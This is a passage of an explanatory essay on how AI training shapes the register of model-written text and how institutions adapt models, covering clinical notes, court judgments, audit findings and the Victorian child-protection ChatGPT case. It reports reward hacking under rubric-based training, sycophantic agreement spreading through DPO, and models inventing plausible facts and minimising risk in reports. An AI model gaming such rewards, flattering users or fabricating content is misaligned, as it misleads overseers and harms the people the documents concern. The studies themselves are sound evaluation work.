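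Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the change in vocabulary. A 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of a trait by 2.6 at β = 0.1, but "nuanced" became about 84 times as common. When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, possibly because they had learned to associate the word with AI.

The experiment may understate what happens in real training. Both versions in each pair came from the tuned model, so participants never saw an abstract in the base model's style. Professional raters also work under different conditions. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality, in which case the task itself would produce the preference. A council member who has to act on a finding reads it differently from someone skimming. For now, the experiment is weak evidence that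 human preferences cause models to overuse certain words.

### Rival explanations

Instruction tuning is the most obvious alternative explanation for the overused words. Juzek and Ward considered it unlikely because nobody had linked the two. But their tuned model had been through both instruction tuning and preference training, so comparing it with the base model can't separate their effects.

Models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage allow a better comparison. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed two such series, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Many differences between the two series in openings, closings and headings were already pronounced after instruction tuning. The later stages widened those differences but narrowed the gap in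 how densely they used lists. Peng and colleagues found that instruction tuning and preference training each tended to make "not X, but Y" more common in open models.

The stage with the larger effect can differ even between models in the same family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage of OLMo 2's training narrowed the range of continuations the model was likely to produce in stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning reduced the measured range by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. A result from one model therefore can't show which stage has the larger effect in another.

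Qiu and colleagues also compared models that five developers released between 2024 and 2026. If all the developers were training towards the same human tastes, their models should grow more alike. The average difference between models fell by 40% in their use of lists but rose by 169% in their closing formulas. A shared preference could explain the change in lists, but it can't easily explain the change in closings, which looks more like the result of each developer's own examples and choices. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the models also differed in size and design.

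Text from other models is a second possible source, and it can enter through preference training itself. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how OLMo 3's developers made half of their DPO comparisons without anyone judging the answers. A large Qwen model wrote one answer, a very small Qwen model wrote the other, and the large model's answer counted as the better one. The paper reports that OLMo 3 agreed with users' mistakes more than twice as often after DPO. Training on only the unjudged half produced more of this agreement than training on only the half judged by a GPT model.

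A model can therefore pick up another model's manner from training that looks like learning from preferences. Reward models may add to this. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled particular models' writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 in magnitude.

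Other habits may begin in the base model's training text. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) attributes models' use of the em dash to Markdown, the notation for headings, lists and bold type that GitHub and many forums use. On this account, a base model learns from Markdown that dashes mark boundaries, and when a user asks for plain prose, the model drops headings and bullet points but keeps the dash because it is also ordinary punctuation.

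Freeburg had twelve tuned models write essays, with and without an instruction to use only plain paragraphs. The instruction removed nearly all headings and lists, but its effect on em dashes varied by model. GPT-4.1 went from 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words to 9.1, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.1 to 0.2. Two Llama models used no em dashes with or without the instruction. Published essays by people averaged 3.2 per 1,000 words, with individual essays ranging from 0.3 to 17.

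The one direct comparison of a base and a tuned model gives the theory little support. The base version of a Llama model used four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and tuning removed them. Freeburg argues that the training text supplies the habit and tuning then strengthens or suppresses it, but admits that this is hard to disprove because it fits any rate of em dash use. The argument does match the equation above, in which π_ref sets how common a trait is at the start and the reward determines how that changes. Headings and bullet points in a court report could also come from the training text and be strengthened or suppressed by tuning.

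Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the hardest cause to assess. A program that marks a mathematics answer ignores its tone, so any effect on register is accidental, and training may include nothing to prevent it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's final stage of this kind has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, differences in headings, openings and closings grew further by the end of this stage, while the content of the two series' answers changed little. Wang and colleagues describe a more visible side effect, in which models rewarded for reasoning start to repeat thoughts and correct themselves needlessly.

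OLMo 3 also includes models made by applying this kind of training directly to the base model. Counting Biber's features in their output would show how this training affects register without instruction tuning or preference training, but no one appears to have done so.

### What private training data conceals

Each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced, so even comparing published models from every stage doesn't fully separate the stages' effects. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five different paths, some of which skip a stage or reverse the order of two. The paper studies models' values, but the same design would work for register if the training data for every stage were available.

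The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their preference and tuning data. An outsider can count how often such a model reassures its readers, but can't tell whether raters preferred reassurance, whether the tuning examples were full of it, or whether an earlier model wrote those examples. The instructions given to raters are usually private too. A company that told its raters to reward friendliness would get the same result as one whose raters liked it anyway, but the two companies would need different remedies.

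Open models reveal little about how human raters' preferences change a model's register. Outsiders can inspect OLMo 3's training, for example, but the comparisons used in its preference training came from models. Most companies with large collections of human comparisons keep them private.

Developers could publish useful counts without releasing the preference comparisons themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues found with a simple count that people had picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time. A developer could publish the same kind of count for hedges, reassurance and headings, with separate figures for chats and formal documents. It would also be useful to know if almost none of the comparisons involved formal documents.

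## Prompting and training a model to follow an institution's conventions

An office that buys a commercial model can't change how the developer trained it, but it can change what the model writes. The simplest way is to put the conventions in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, alters the model's internal numbers so that it writes in the house style without instructions in the prompt. Reinforcement learning with a reward designed for one kind of document goes further, because the model learns from its own drafts and can find ways to score well that nobody showed it.

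### Style guides in the prompt

An audit office with a manual can paste the relevant pages into the prompt. Many hospital wards have no manual, so Koraş, Bahnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conditioning Clinical Text Generation for User Control*, had a model write guidelines from existing documents. They used 109,168 hospital discharge summaries and worked on two sections, the account of the patient's stay and the instructions for the patient. Clinicians' styles are so distinctive that colleagues can often recognise the author. A test that compares a draft with one real summary therefore penalises a model for not matching that clinician's style, even when the prompt doesn't specify whose style to use.

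For each section, a Llama model read the real text and wrote guidance in one of two forms. Style guidelines described features such as tone, layout, abbreviations and intended readers. Writing instructions covered the same features, added the document's purpose and an outline, and used terms a non-specialist could follow. A second model then wrote the section from the rest of the patient's record, with the guidance in its prompt. The score is the average of eight automatic measures of how well the generated section matches the real one.

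| Guidance in the prompt | Large model, prompted only | Small model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 0.363 |
| Style guidelines | 0.184 | 0.399 |
| Writing instructions | 0.210 | 0.420 |

Describing the style barely helped the large model. Instructions on how to write helped more, and they worked as well as three sample summaries in the prompt while being much shorter. But the fine-tuned small model did better with no guidance than the large model did with either kind.

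These gains are probably larger than a hospital ward would get. The model that wrote the guidelines had just read the answer, which nobody has for a new patient. It was told not to reveal patient details, but even an outline contains clues, since an instruction to include a paragraph on wound care implies that there was a wound. Scores for factual agreement rose along with scores for wording. Koraş and colleagues suggest that the factual scores may respond to style, or that the guidelines may accidentally hint at the content.

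They also had a medical student spend 95 hours writing 200 guidelines by hand, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.403 with these, against 0.415 with machine-written instructions for the same patients. But the student also wrote each guideline to fit one text, so the experiment didn't test a single guideline used for every patient, which is what a ward would write.

*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by working from a writer's earlier texts. A model compiles a guide to the writer's patterns in 28 aspects of style, including paragraph structure and the naming of sections. The guide supports each pattern with quotations and, for 22 of the aspects, notes what to avoid. The model then drafts a text, checks it against the guide and revises it. An audit manager could read the guide and strike out a mistaken rule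 before anyone used it, which she can't do with a fine-tuned model's weights. But she would have to combine guides from several auditors, because each guide describes one person's habits.

A model also has to follow a guide in the prompt alongside everything else there. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that models performed worse when given long lists of requirements, and a list of 28 aspects of style is long. Sample documents aren't an easy substitute, since they did little to bring models' registers closer to people's in experiments by Nieth and colleagues.

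### Principles inferred from radiology reports

Li, Renner and colleagues (2026), in *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*, combined a written guide with fine-tuning. They worked with chest X-ray reports from a Stanford collection, in three steps:

1. A program grouped 2,000 reports by similarity, to find out how reporting styles varied.
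2. A language model read pairs of reports and listed the stylistic features that each pair shared. The researchers merged similar features and removed duplicates. They call the resulting list a constitution, after constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles.
3. They fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that accepts images, on 25,245 X-rays and their reports. Every training prompt contained the constitution and an instruction to use five headings: narrative, history, comparison, impression and summary.

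The constitution specifies a predictable order of sections, active voice, standard terminology and brevity. It separates findings from their interpretation, much as a SOAP note does. It also requires the model to protect confidentiality and avoid unsupported speculation.

The researchers then compared the model's reports on 2,000 new X-rays with the radiologists' own. BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of four words, rose from 0.006 for the untuned model to 0.308 for the tuned one. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts have in the same order, rose from 0.171 to 0.484. Li and colleagues put the first increase at 5,000%, but most of that figure reflects the untuned model's near-zero score, which they attribute to its mismatched format.

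The experiment can't show whether the constitution helped, because it didn't include a comparison model fine-tuned on the same reports without it. A model would learn a good deal of radiologists' style from 25,245 real reports alone. The first step also contributed less than it seems to, because the five groups differed mainly in disease and only one stood out for its style. The smallest group, with 32 reports, has the label −1, which the clustering program normally gives to items that fit no group. The researchers also didn't check that their principles distinguish a radiologist's writing from a model's, whereas Ma and colleagues did so by pairing courts' wording with models' wording.

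A more serious problem is that the model learns to fill in a patient's history and a comparison with earlier scans when, as Li and colleagues describe it, its only information about the patient is an X-ray. The best it can do in those sections is write something typical, such as "no change since the previous study". The constitution forbids unsupported speculation, but the reports the model learns to imitate contain facts it could only guess. The researchers tested overlap in wording and left clinical accuracy for later work, so nobody knows how often the model guessed wrong.

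### Learning from professionals' edits

When a doctor corrects a draft before signing it, she gives better evidence of what she wants than a paid rater choosing between two chat answers, because she needs the result. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to train a model on such corrections:

- The model can imitate the edited text. This works badly if the doctor fixed only the worst faults.
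- The model can learn to prefer the edited text to its own draft, which assumes only that the edit was an improvement.
- The number of changes can count as a cost, so that the model learns to write drafts that need fewer of them. The objective is the usual one for preference training, with the edit cost subtracted in place of a reward added.

None of these methods works best in every situation. In tests with simulated users, Misra and colleagues did better by training a model with each method and then choosing between the models based on how much the users edited the output.

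All three methods can go wrong when the doctor has information that the model lacks. Suppose recordings of consultations never mention allergies, and 80% of a clinic's patients have none. If the draft doesn't mention allergies either, the doctor adds "No known drug allergies" for most patients and "Allergic to penicillin" for the rest, an average of 3.8 words per patient. If the draft always says "No known drug allergies", she changes nothing for 80% of patients and makes four word changes for each of the others, an average of 0.8 per patient. A model trained to minimise edits will therefore learn to guess that patients have no allergies. If the doctor overlooks a wrong guess, the edit count falls further, because uncorrected errors aren't counted.

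Additions of this kind are common. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 encounters in which a clinician edited a note that an AI tool had drafted from a recorded consultation. Five of the six researchers are affiliated with Abridge AI, which makes such tools. The team estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one edit that the model's inputs didn't support.

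That figure is less certain than readers might expect from the 30,000. It comes from multiplying the 57% of notes that a model flagged by the 80% of flags that one of the researchers confirmed when checking 20 encounters, which gives 45.6%. With so few checked, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, so the estimate could range from a third to just over a half. Any unsupported edits in notes the model didn't flag would raise the estimate.

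An edit can be correct even when the recording doesn't support it. Sam's doctor pressed on his bruise, but if she didn't say aloud that it was non-tender, the recording won't include that finding, and she would be right to add "non-tender" to the draft. However, a model trained on many such edits could learn to write "non-tender" after every mention of a bruise.

### Three ways to sort an edit

Jeong and colleagues break each set of changes into atomic edits, the smallest changes that serve a single purpose, and sort them in three ways.

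- An edit is clinical if it changes the medical content and non-clinical if it changes only the format or style. Clinical edits correct an error, supply something missing, cut what isn't needed, make a statement more specific or adjust how certain it sounds.
- A clinical edit is grounded if the material that the model received can explain it, and ungrounded if it can't.
- An edit is global if most clinicians would make it and personal if it reflects one clinician's taste, such as a liking for bullet points or for "y.o." instead of "year old".

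Real edits are confidential, so the researchers built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. They selected 5,821 hospital stays and had three small models use the patient's earlier notes to draft the section of the discharge summary that recounts the stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written, first in medical content and then in format and style. The edits are semi-synthetic because a model made them using material from real summaries.

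Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and found all of them reasonable, but the edits were probably heavier than a busy doctor's would be. One model's drafts grew from an average of 107 words to 305.

GPT-5.5 filtered the edits by tagging each one and undoing those tagged for removal. One filter removed edits the notes didn't support, and a stricter one also removed personal edits. The tags agreed with clinicians' judgments of whether the notes supported an edit in 75% to 80% of cases. On whether an edit was personal, they agreed with the experts in only 13 of 25 cases, about what chance would produce, and the experts were unanimous on just 16.

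The researchers fine-tuned each small model on its own drafts in edited form, with and without the filters. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B were:

| Training | Clinician's facts that the model included | Model's statements that the notes supported | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 90.0% | 3.39 |
| All edits | 33.1% | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| Without ungrounded edits | 32.5% | 88.0% | 3.32 |

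Training on all the edits nearly doubled the share of the clinician's facts that the model included, but its accuracy fell by 1.45 points. Removing the ungrounded edits kept almost all of the gain with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on all the edits also lowered the accuracy of the other two models, from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama and from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma, which had started low.

Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten of the stays without knowing which model had written them. In eight cases, they judged the original models' summaries better grounded than those of the models trained on all edits. When the training left out ungrounded edits, they judged the original models' summaries better grounded in only one case.

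The filter has to catch nearly every ungrounded edit. When the researchers removed 30% of the ungrounded edits that the tagger had found, Qwen's accuracy was 2.21. It rose to 2.40 with half removed, 2.72 with three quarters removed and 3.32 with all of them removed, with the largest increase coming from the last step. The tagger makes mistakes, so some ungrounded edits presumably remained even then, and a better tagger might raise accuracy further.

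One reason for caution is that MIMIC-III lacks some of the notes that the clinicians had, so some edits may only look ungrounded. Another is that GPT-5.5 both made and filtered the edits, though the main results largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering.

The stricter filter is harder to recommend to an institution. It improved some scores for accuracy, but it made the summaries less like the clinicians' own, and nurse practitioners found them worse grounded than the original models' in four of the ten cases. It also treats bullet points, abbreviations and the order of problems as personal taste. That makes sense for a company with customers in many hospitals, but a hospital whose doctors all write "y.o." would want its model to learn that abbreviation. The hospital could instead keep a stylistic edit if most of its doctors make it.

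### What finished documents teach

Training on an office's finished documents instead of on edits may not avoid these problems. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned the three models on summaries that clinicians had written themselves. On every measure, all three models' summaries became more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patient's notes.

This happens because fine-tuning makes the target text more probable given the input. If the target contains a fact that the input lacks, the model can't learn where the fact came from. It learns only that documents of this kind have a fact of that kind in that place. Training a model to imitate an institution's documents can therefore teach it to invent their contents, and the better it learns the genre, the more plausible its inventions will be.

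An audit office faces the same risk if it trains a model on 2,000 published findings, each paired only with a one-line request such as "write the finding on payment approvals". The requests don't contain the numbers in the findings, so the model will learn that a finding gives a sample size and will make one up. The office should pair each finding with its workpapers and remove any statement that they don't support. Where a finding needs a fact that the input lacks, the training text could have a marked gap, such as "[number of payments tested]", so that the model learns to leave one too.

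### Rewards for one kind of document

Fine-tuning on judgments can produce text that is, in the words of Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization*, "stylistically plausible but legally unreliable". They fine-tune a small model on Chinese criminal judgments and then add reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 judgments for each case, and a program compares them with the real one. The reward has three parts:

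- 60% is for the law: whether the statutes, charges, prison term and fine match.
- 30% is for form: how closely the reasoning and judgment sections resemble the real ones, with nothing for a missing section.
- 10% is for the model's reasoning before it writes, which has to be of suitable length and not too repetitive.

On a combined measure of precision and completeness, the smaller of the two models improved from 0.67 after fine-tuning alone to 0.72 with the full system at citing the right statutes, and from 0.90 to 0.93 at naming the right charges. It became slightly worse at setting fines. The full system also had a better tool for finding statutes, so the gains can't be attributed to the reward alone.

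Form can dominate training on some cases even if it makes up only 30% of the reward, because the training method scores each judgment relative to the others for the same case. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three judgments get the law equally wrong and have form scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Their rewards are just 0.015 apart, but subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Three judgments with equally good form and legal scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would get the same values. So when a case is too hard for the model, training on it can depend entirely on form, whatever weight the designers gave it.

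A register score can also serve directly as a reward. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) measure how far a legal text departs from real Chinese judicial documents in five respects: its legal terms, emotive words, rate of conjunctions, sentence lengths and use of common three- to six-word phrases. They divide each departure by the average for real documents, and the reward is the negative average of the five results.

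This score picked the better text in 79% of pairs from the collection Ma and colleagues built. One general-purpose reward model was almost as accurate, at 78.5%, but another was right only 52.5% of the time.

The reward is defined so that real documents score about −1 on average and the best possible score is 0. A model can therefore score higher than real judges by writing prose that is closer to the average than theirs. Models' texts already vary less than people's, and training hard on this reward could reduce that variation further.

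The score also doesn't depend on the case. A program computes it from the draft alone, so reversing which party has to pay would hardly change it. Cai and colleagues therefore add separate rewards for legal content and for reasoning, which mostly come from a model judge that is given the question. *DocReward* (2025) similarly describes a reward model that scores the layout and visual style of a document's pages but, by design, not the quality of the text, so a well-formatted audit finding with invented figures could score very well.

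Rewards for grounding can act as a counterweight. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list the facts in each consultation, then rewarded a small Llama model for SOAP notes that included those facts and no others. After training, the consultation supported 90% of the notes' statements, up from 84%. The notes included 69% of the facts, up from 65%, but still left out almost a third.

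Jhaveri and colleagues suggest adding a site's own style preferences to the reward. *ASCRIBE* (2026), a project on Thai SOAP notes, rewards correct format alongside completeness and grounding.

### How a model can game a rubric

Many developers reward a model according to a rubric, a list of criteria that a model judge checks. An audit office could use the four elements of a finding as its rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show how this kind of training can go wrong in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three leading models check the results.

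With the weak judge, the trained model increasingly received credit it didn't deserve. In medicine, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

The judges made three kinds of mistake in similar proportions. Translated to an audit finding, they would look like this:

- The rubric asks for the number of exceptions and the number tested, and the judge accepts a draft with only the first.
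- The draft never names a rule, but the judge infers one and gives credit for it.
- The rubric asks for the section of the purchasing policy, and the judge accepts a paragraph about good purchasing practice.

A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. The three checkers compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and concision by 2.91.

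Mahmoud and colleagues think that the rubrics' design may be responsible. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong. They found a correlation but didn't test the cause by changing the weights.

An institution's genre conventions mostly list the parts a document must have. A model rewarded for including criteria, condition, cause and effect in an audit finding can earn full marks by making up a cause. The reward for each element should depend on whether the workpapers support it, and a draft in which the model reports that the auditors could not establish the cause should score as well as one with a supported cause.

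Two newer proposals try to make rubrics harder to exploit. A model can satisfy a criterion like "well organised" every time by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that no fixed template reliably scores well. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts. Dropping criteria at random can't add one that the rubric never had, so an office would still need to look for missing penalties before training.

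The training reward won't show the problem either. With the weak judge, the model's performance on an outside medical test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward kept rising. An office that trains this way needs its own reviewers to mark some drafts without the rubric, and should end training when their marks stop improving.

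## How the wrong register changes what a report says

A worker who opens ChatGPT in a browser gets none of this preparation. In or around September 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria used it to help write a protection application report for the Children's Court. OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* gives the fullest account of what followed.

The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders, and the department wanted a final order. Early on, the report described how the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. Later, it presented the same doll as a notable strength, citing the parents' provision of "age-appropriate toys" as evidence of their efforts to nurture the child's development.

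The worker's team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a lawyer for the department raised concerns about the report's unusual language and its risk assessment. The worker admitted using ChatGPT, and the department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. According to OVIC, the faults did not change any decision by the department or the court about the child.

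The department found much of the wording too positive and elaborate, with odd linking words, American spelling and some sentences that made no sense. Other passages were so simple that they played down the possible long-term effects on the child. None of this matched the clear and concise style that the department's court report guide requires. The department told OVIC, a privacy regulator, that the positive wording "minimises the level of risk posed to the child" and could have led to an intervention that was too weak. OVIC classed the descriptions of the parents and the risks as inaccurate personal information, even though the problem might look like one of tone.

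### Which faults were faults of register

The doll and the wording were different kinds of fault. One way to tell them apart is to imagine rewriting each passage in the style described in the guide, with the same content, and see whether the problem goes away.

Plainer wording doesn't fix the error about the doll. "The parents have given the child toys suitable for the child's age" is short and plain, and just as wrong. The draft failed to connect the toys with the father's conduct, though both were in the same report. OVIC attributes this to ChatGPT's poor grasp of context, but ChatGPT may never have been given the context. Only the worker knew what went into the prompts, and someone who pasted in one part of the report at a time could have included the toys without the father's conduct.

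A current model with the whole file would probably notice the connection. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026, but said the department could ask for changes sooner if models became better at understanding context.

A genre convention may have contributed. A protection application report has a part for family strengths and protective factors, because a court that may remove a child needs to know what the parents do well. But a writer may feel obliged to fill that part even when the file contains few real strengths. A chat model, whose training may already favour an encouraging tone, could easily present an ordinary toy as one. We can't tell from OVIC's evidence whether that happened here. A careful worker with such a file would write that the assessment had found few protective factors.

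The department singled out the phrase "alleged misconduct" as minimising the father's behaviour, but only "misconduct" is in the wrong register, because it could mean anything from rudeness to rape. "Alleged" is correct for a charge that no court has yet decided, though a model told only to sound less soft might delete it and present an accusation as a fact. A report in the right register would name the offence and state that the father had been charged with it, which would make clear both how serious the alleged act is and how much has been proved.

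Praise is harder to classify because it adds content. Suppose the worker in Sam's case writes:

> Ms Reed took Sam to a doctor the day after the fall.

A chat assistant might turn this into:

> Ms Reed demonstrated her unwavering commitment to Sam's wellbeing by promptly seeking medical attention.

The new sentence includes a motive and an opinion about whether a day's wait was prompt. "Unwavering" also covers the rest of Sam's life, which the worker did not see. Evaluative words like these would be a harmless kindness in a message to Sam's aunt, since nobody would act on them. In a court report they can be a false statement, because a magistrate would reasonably read them as a professional's assessment of the mother and could count them as a protective factor.

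The worker had used ChatGPT partly to save time and partly to make work look more professional, for example by turning dot points into full paragraphs. The department's idea of professional writing was nearly the opposite, judging by its current manual, which recommends short sentences and bare dot points. A general-purpose chat assistant will probably write in the style the worker considered professional unless someone gives it the manual.

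### The other 100 cases

Senior staff then reviewed all 796 cases the worker's unit had handled over 12 months and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. Most signs were in the language, such as overly positive descriptions, unusual terminology and American spelling, though inaccurate information also counted. OVIC published three extracts, which have different faults.

The first is praise of the kind above, which credits someone with "genuine care and unwavering dedication" and calls the family's strengths "a testament to the support system". It describes no event that a lawyer could ask about.

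OVIC gives the second as an example of sophisticated language, but its worse problem is that it turns a mother's opinion of her own parenting into the department's finding. It begins, "The mother highlighted the positive co-parenting relationship between herself and the father." "Highlighted" implies that the relationship really is positive, so the verb commits the writer to the mother's view. The next sentence doesn't mention her and states that the parents "effectively communicate". Under the manual's rule on sources, the worker would have written something like "The mother told me that she and the father communicate well", and a magistrate would know how much weight to give it.

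The third extract describes a family home as a "cluttered mess", with empty pizza boxes, "a musty odor" and mildew "creeping up the walls". It is written like fiction, and this works against the parents. It has no date and no "I saw", and any writer might invent most of its details for a dirty house. Readers can't tell from the text which details the worker noted. If the worker noted all of them, the passage is only overwritten, but if the worker just typed "house dirty, dishes in sink", the mildew is false evidence against the family.

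The figure of 100 does not measure how often staff used ChatGPT. The department chose this unit because of the worker and already had wider concerns about the quality of the unit's practice. Reviewers often found it hard to tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor work, and they sometimes disagreed. They could not check their answers because the department could not see what its staff had typed. The count could therefore have wrongly included a worker who liked long words and missed a ChatGPT draft in plain English.

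The reviewers thought none of these cases had the same potential to affect a risk assessment as the first report, and OVIC agreed after reading nine samples. The department called the original case an isolated incident. On this evidence, language in the wrong register appeared in many documents but rarely did serious damage.

### Social workers on AI transcription tools

Since then, many social workers have moved from general chat assistants to transcription tools, which record a conversation and draft a case note from it. Some of that text reaches judges. The speaker in a family justice lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) said that court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content", in part because social workers use these tools.

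The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied AI transcription tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and published its findings in February 2026. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, described the work in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The institute conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with managers and technical experts.

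Several social workers had the opposite complaint about register from Victoria's. They found the drafts "very academic and very formal" and "not as person-centred", according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. One told the institute that her tool referred to children in a "horrific" way, and that she spent a lot of time correcting it. Children may ask to read their files when they grow up, so the wording matters to them as well as to the professionals.

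Cold wording can also lose evidence. Suppose Sam told a social worker, "Mummy and Daddy shout and I go under the bed." A formal draft might report that he "experiences exposure to verbal conflict within the home". That leaves out who shouted and what Sam did, and a judge could not tell that it came from a four-year-old.

The most serious error in the interviews was, by the social worker's account, an invention that no change of style would have fixed. A tool recorded signs of suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide, when the client had "at no point" talked about it, and she removed the entry. Errors of style and errors of fact can be harder to separate when a formal term also has a technical meaning, as many do. The Ontario therapist's "anxious" came back as "has anxiety", which is a diagnosis, though the change may have been meant only to sound clinical.

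Other errors had little to do with register. Some records had the wrong names, and others mentioned the weather or a pet when they should have described how the parents' arguments were distressing a child.

When a tool replaces a person's words with its own, a recording may be the only way to settle what the person said. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warns that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard, as Hilborne (2026) reports in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*. A parent who tells the court "I didn't say that" may then have no way to prove it. Lefley also warns that a parent could falsely dispute an accurate record, knowing that nobody can check it. Both problems are worse when the note is in the tool's register, because a paraphrase doesn't show the court the original words.

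These interviews can't show how common the faults are. Bruff explained that local authorities mostly measure the time the tools save, not the quality of the records. The social workers were enthusiastic on the whole, and some had halved the time they spent on documents. Some checked a draft in two minutes, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. None reported leaving errors in their own records, though some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work.

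### The same needs in gentler words

To count differences in tone, a researcher needs two records that should produce the same summary. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made such pairs from social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people in a London local authority, using a language model to produce a version of each with the person's gender changed. He left out texts that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and discarded any pair whose sentences did not match in number and length.

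Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, so each model wrote 3,702 summaries about women and the same number about men. Two were from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and the other two were older models from the same companies.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the sexes on any measure. Gemma used about 5% more words for physical health problems and 8% more for mental health when the person was a man. Its choice of individual words differed more:

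| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The first row reflects a tendency to open women's summaries with a phrase such as "The text describes". Summaries of men more often began with the man himself. One man had a "serious fall and fractured bone in his neck", while the matching summary for a woman described her "current situation and her healthcare needs". Another man was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching summary for a woman referred to "subsequent health complications".

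Rickman separates two kinds of bias that correspond roughly to the distinction in the Victorian case. Linguistic bias is a matter of register, where the same information is worded differently, as when a man with dementia is "unable to meet his needs at home" and a woman with dementia "requires assistance with daily living activities". Inclusion bias is a difference in which information the summary contains. In one pair of summaries, the man lives alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman is independent "despite her limitations".

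In practice, the two kinds overlap. "Health complications" is more general than "delirium", and it also removes the diagnosis. Invented illnesses in the men's summaries rarely explained the gentler wording in the women's. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added one that was not in the original. The main difference was that Gemma left out women's problems.

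This kind of politeness can harm the person it describes. Councils allocate care by need, so a manager comparing the two summaries might reasonably see the man as more urgent. Rickman did not test this by showing the summaries to care managers, and an in-person assessment could correct the impression. He also picked the paired examples to illustrate the contrast, which is much weaker in the totals. "Disabled" appeared only 18 times in 3,702 summaries of men.

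Over half of England's local authorities were using language models to support social workers by August 2025, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), but that figure does not show how many, if any, used Gemma. The version of Gemma that Rickman tested was also small and is now old. His results for Llama 3 may be more useful to a council, because they show that a model of similar size and age could summarise the same records without the gender difference. A council can run the same test on any tool before buying it.

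### How the Victorian report came to light

A manager who read only the woman's summary would have no reason to object to it, since the bias is visible only when it is compared with the man's. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute similarly writes that social workers might find a slight but persistent gender bias harder to spot than content that is plainly wrong.

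The Victorian report was much easier to spot, probably because of its odd language, though this explanation is an inference and not one of OVIC's findings. The lawyer also doubted the risk assessment, and might have questioned the passage about the doll however the report was worded. But the manager had signed off a report with the same contradiction, and the unusual wording led the lawyer to suspect ChatGPT.

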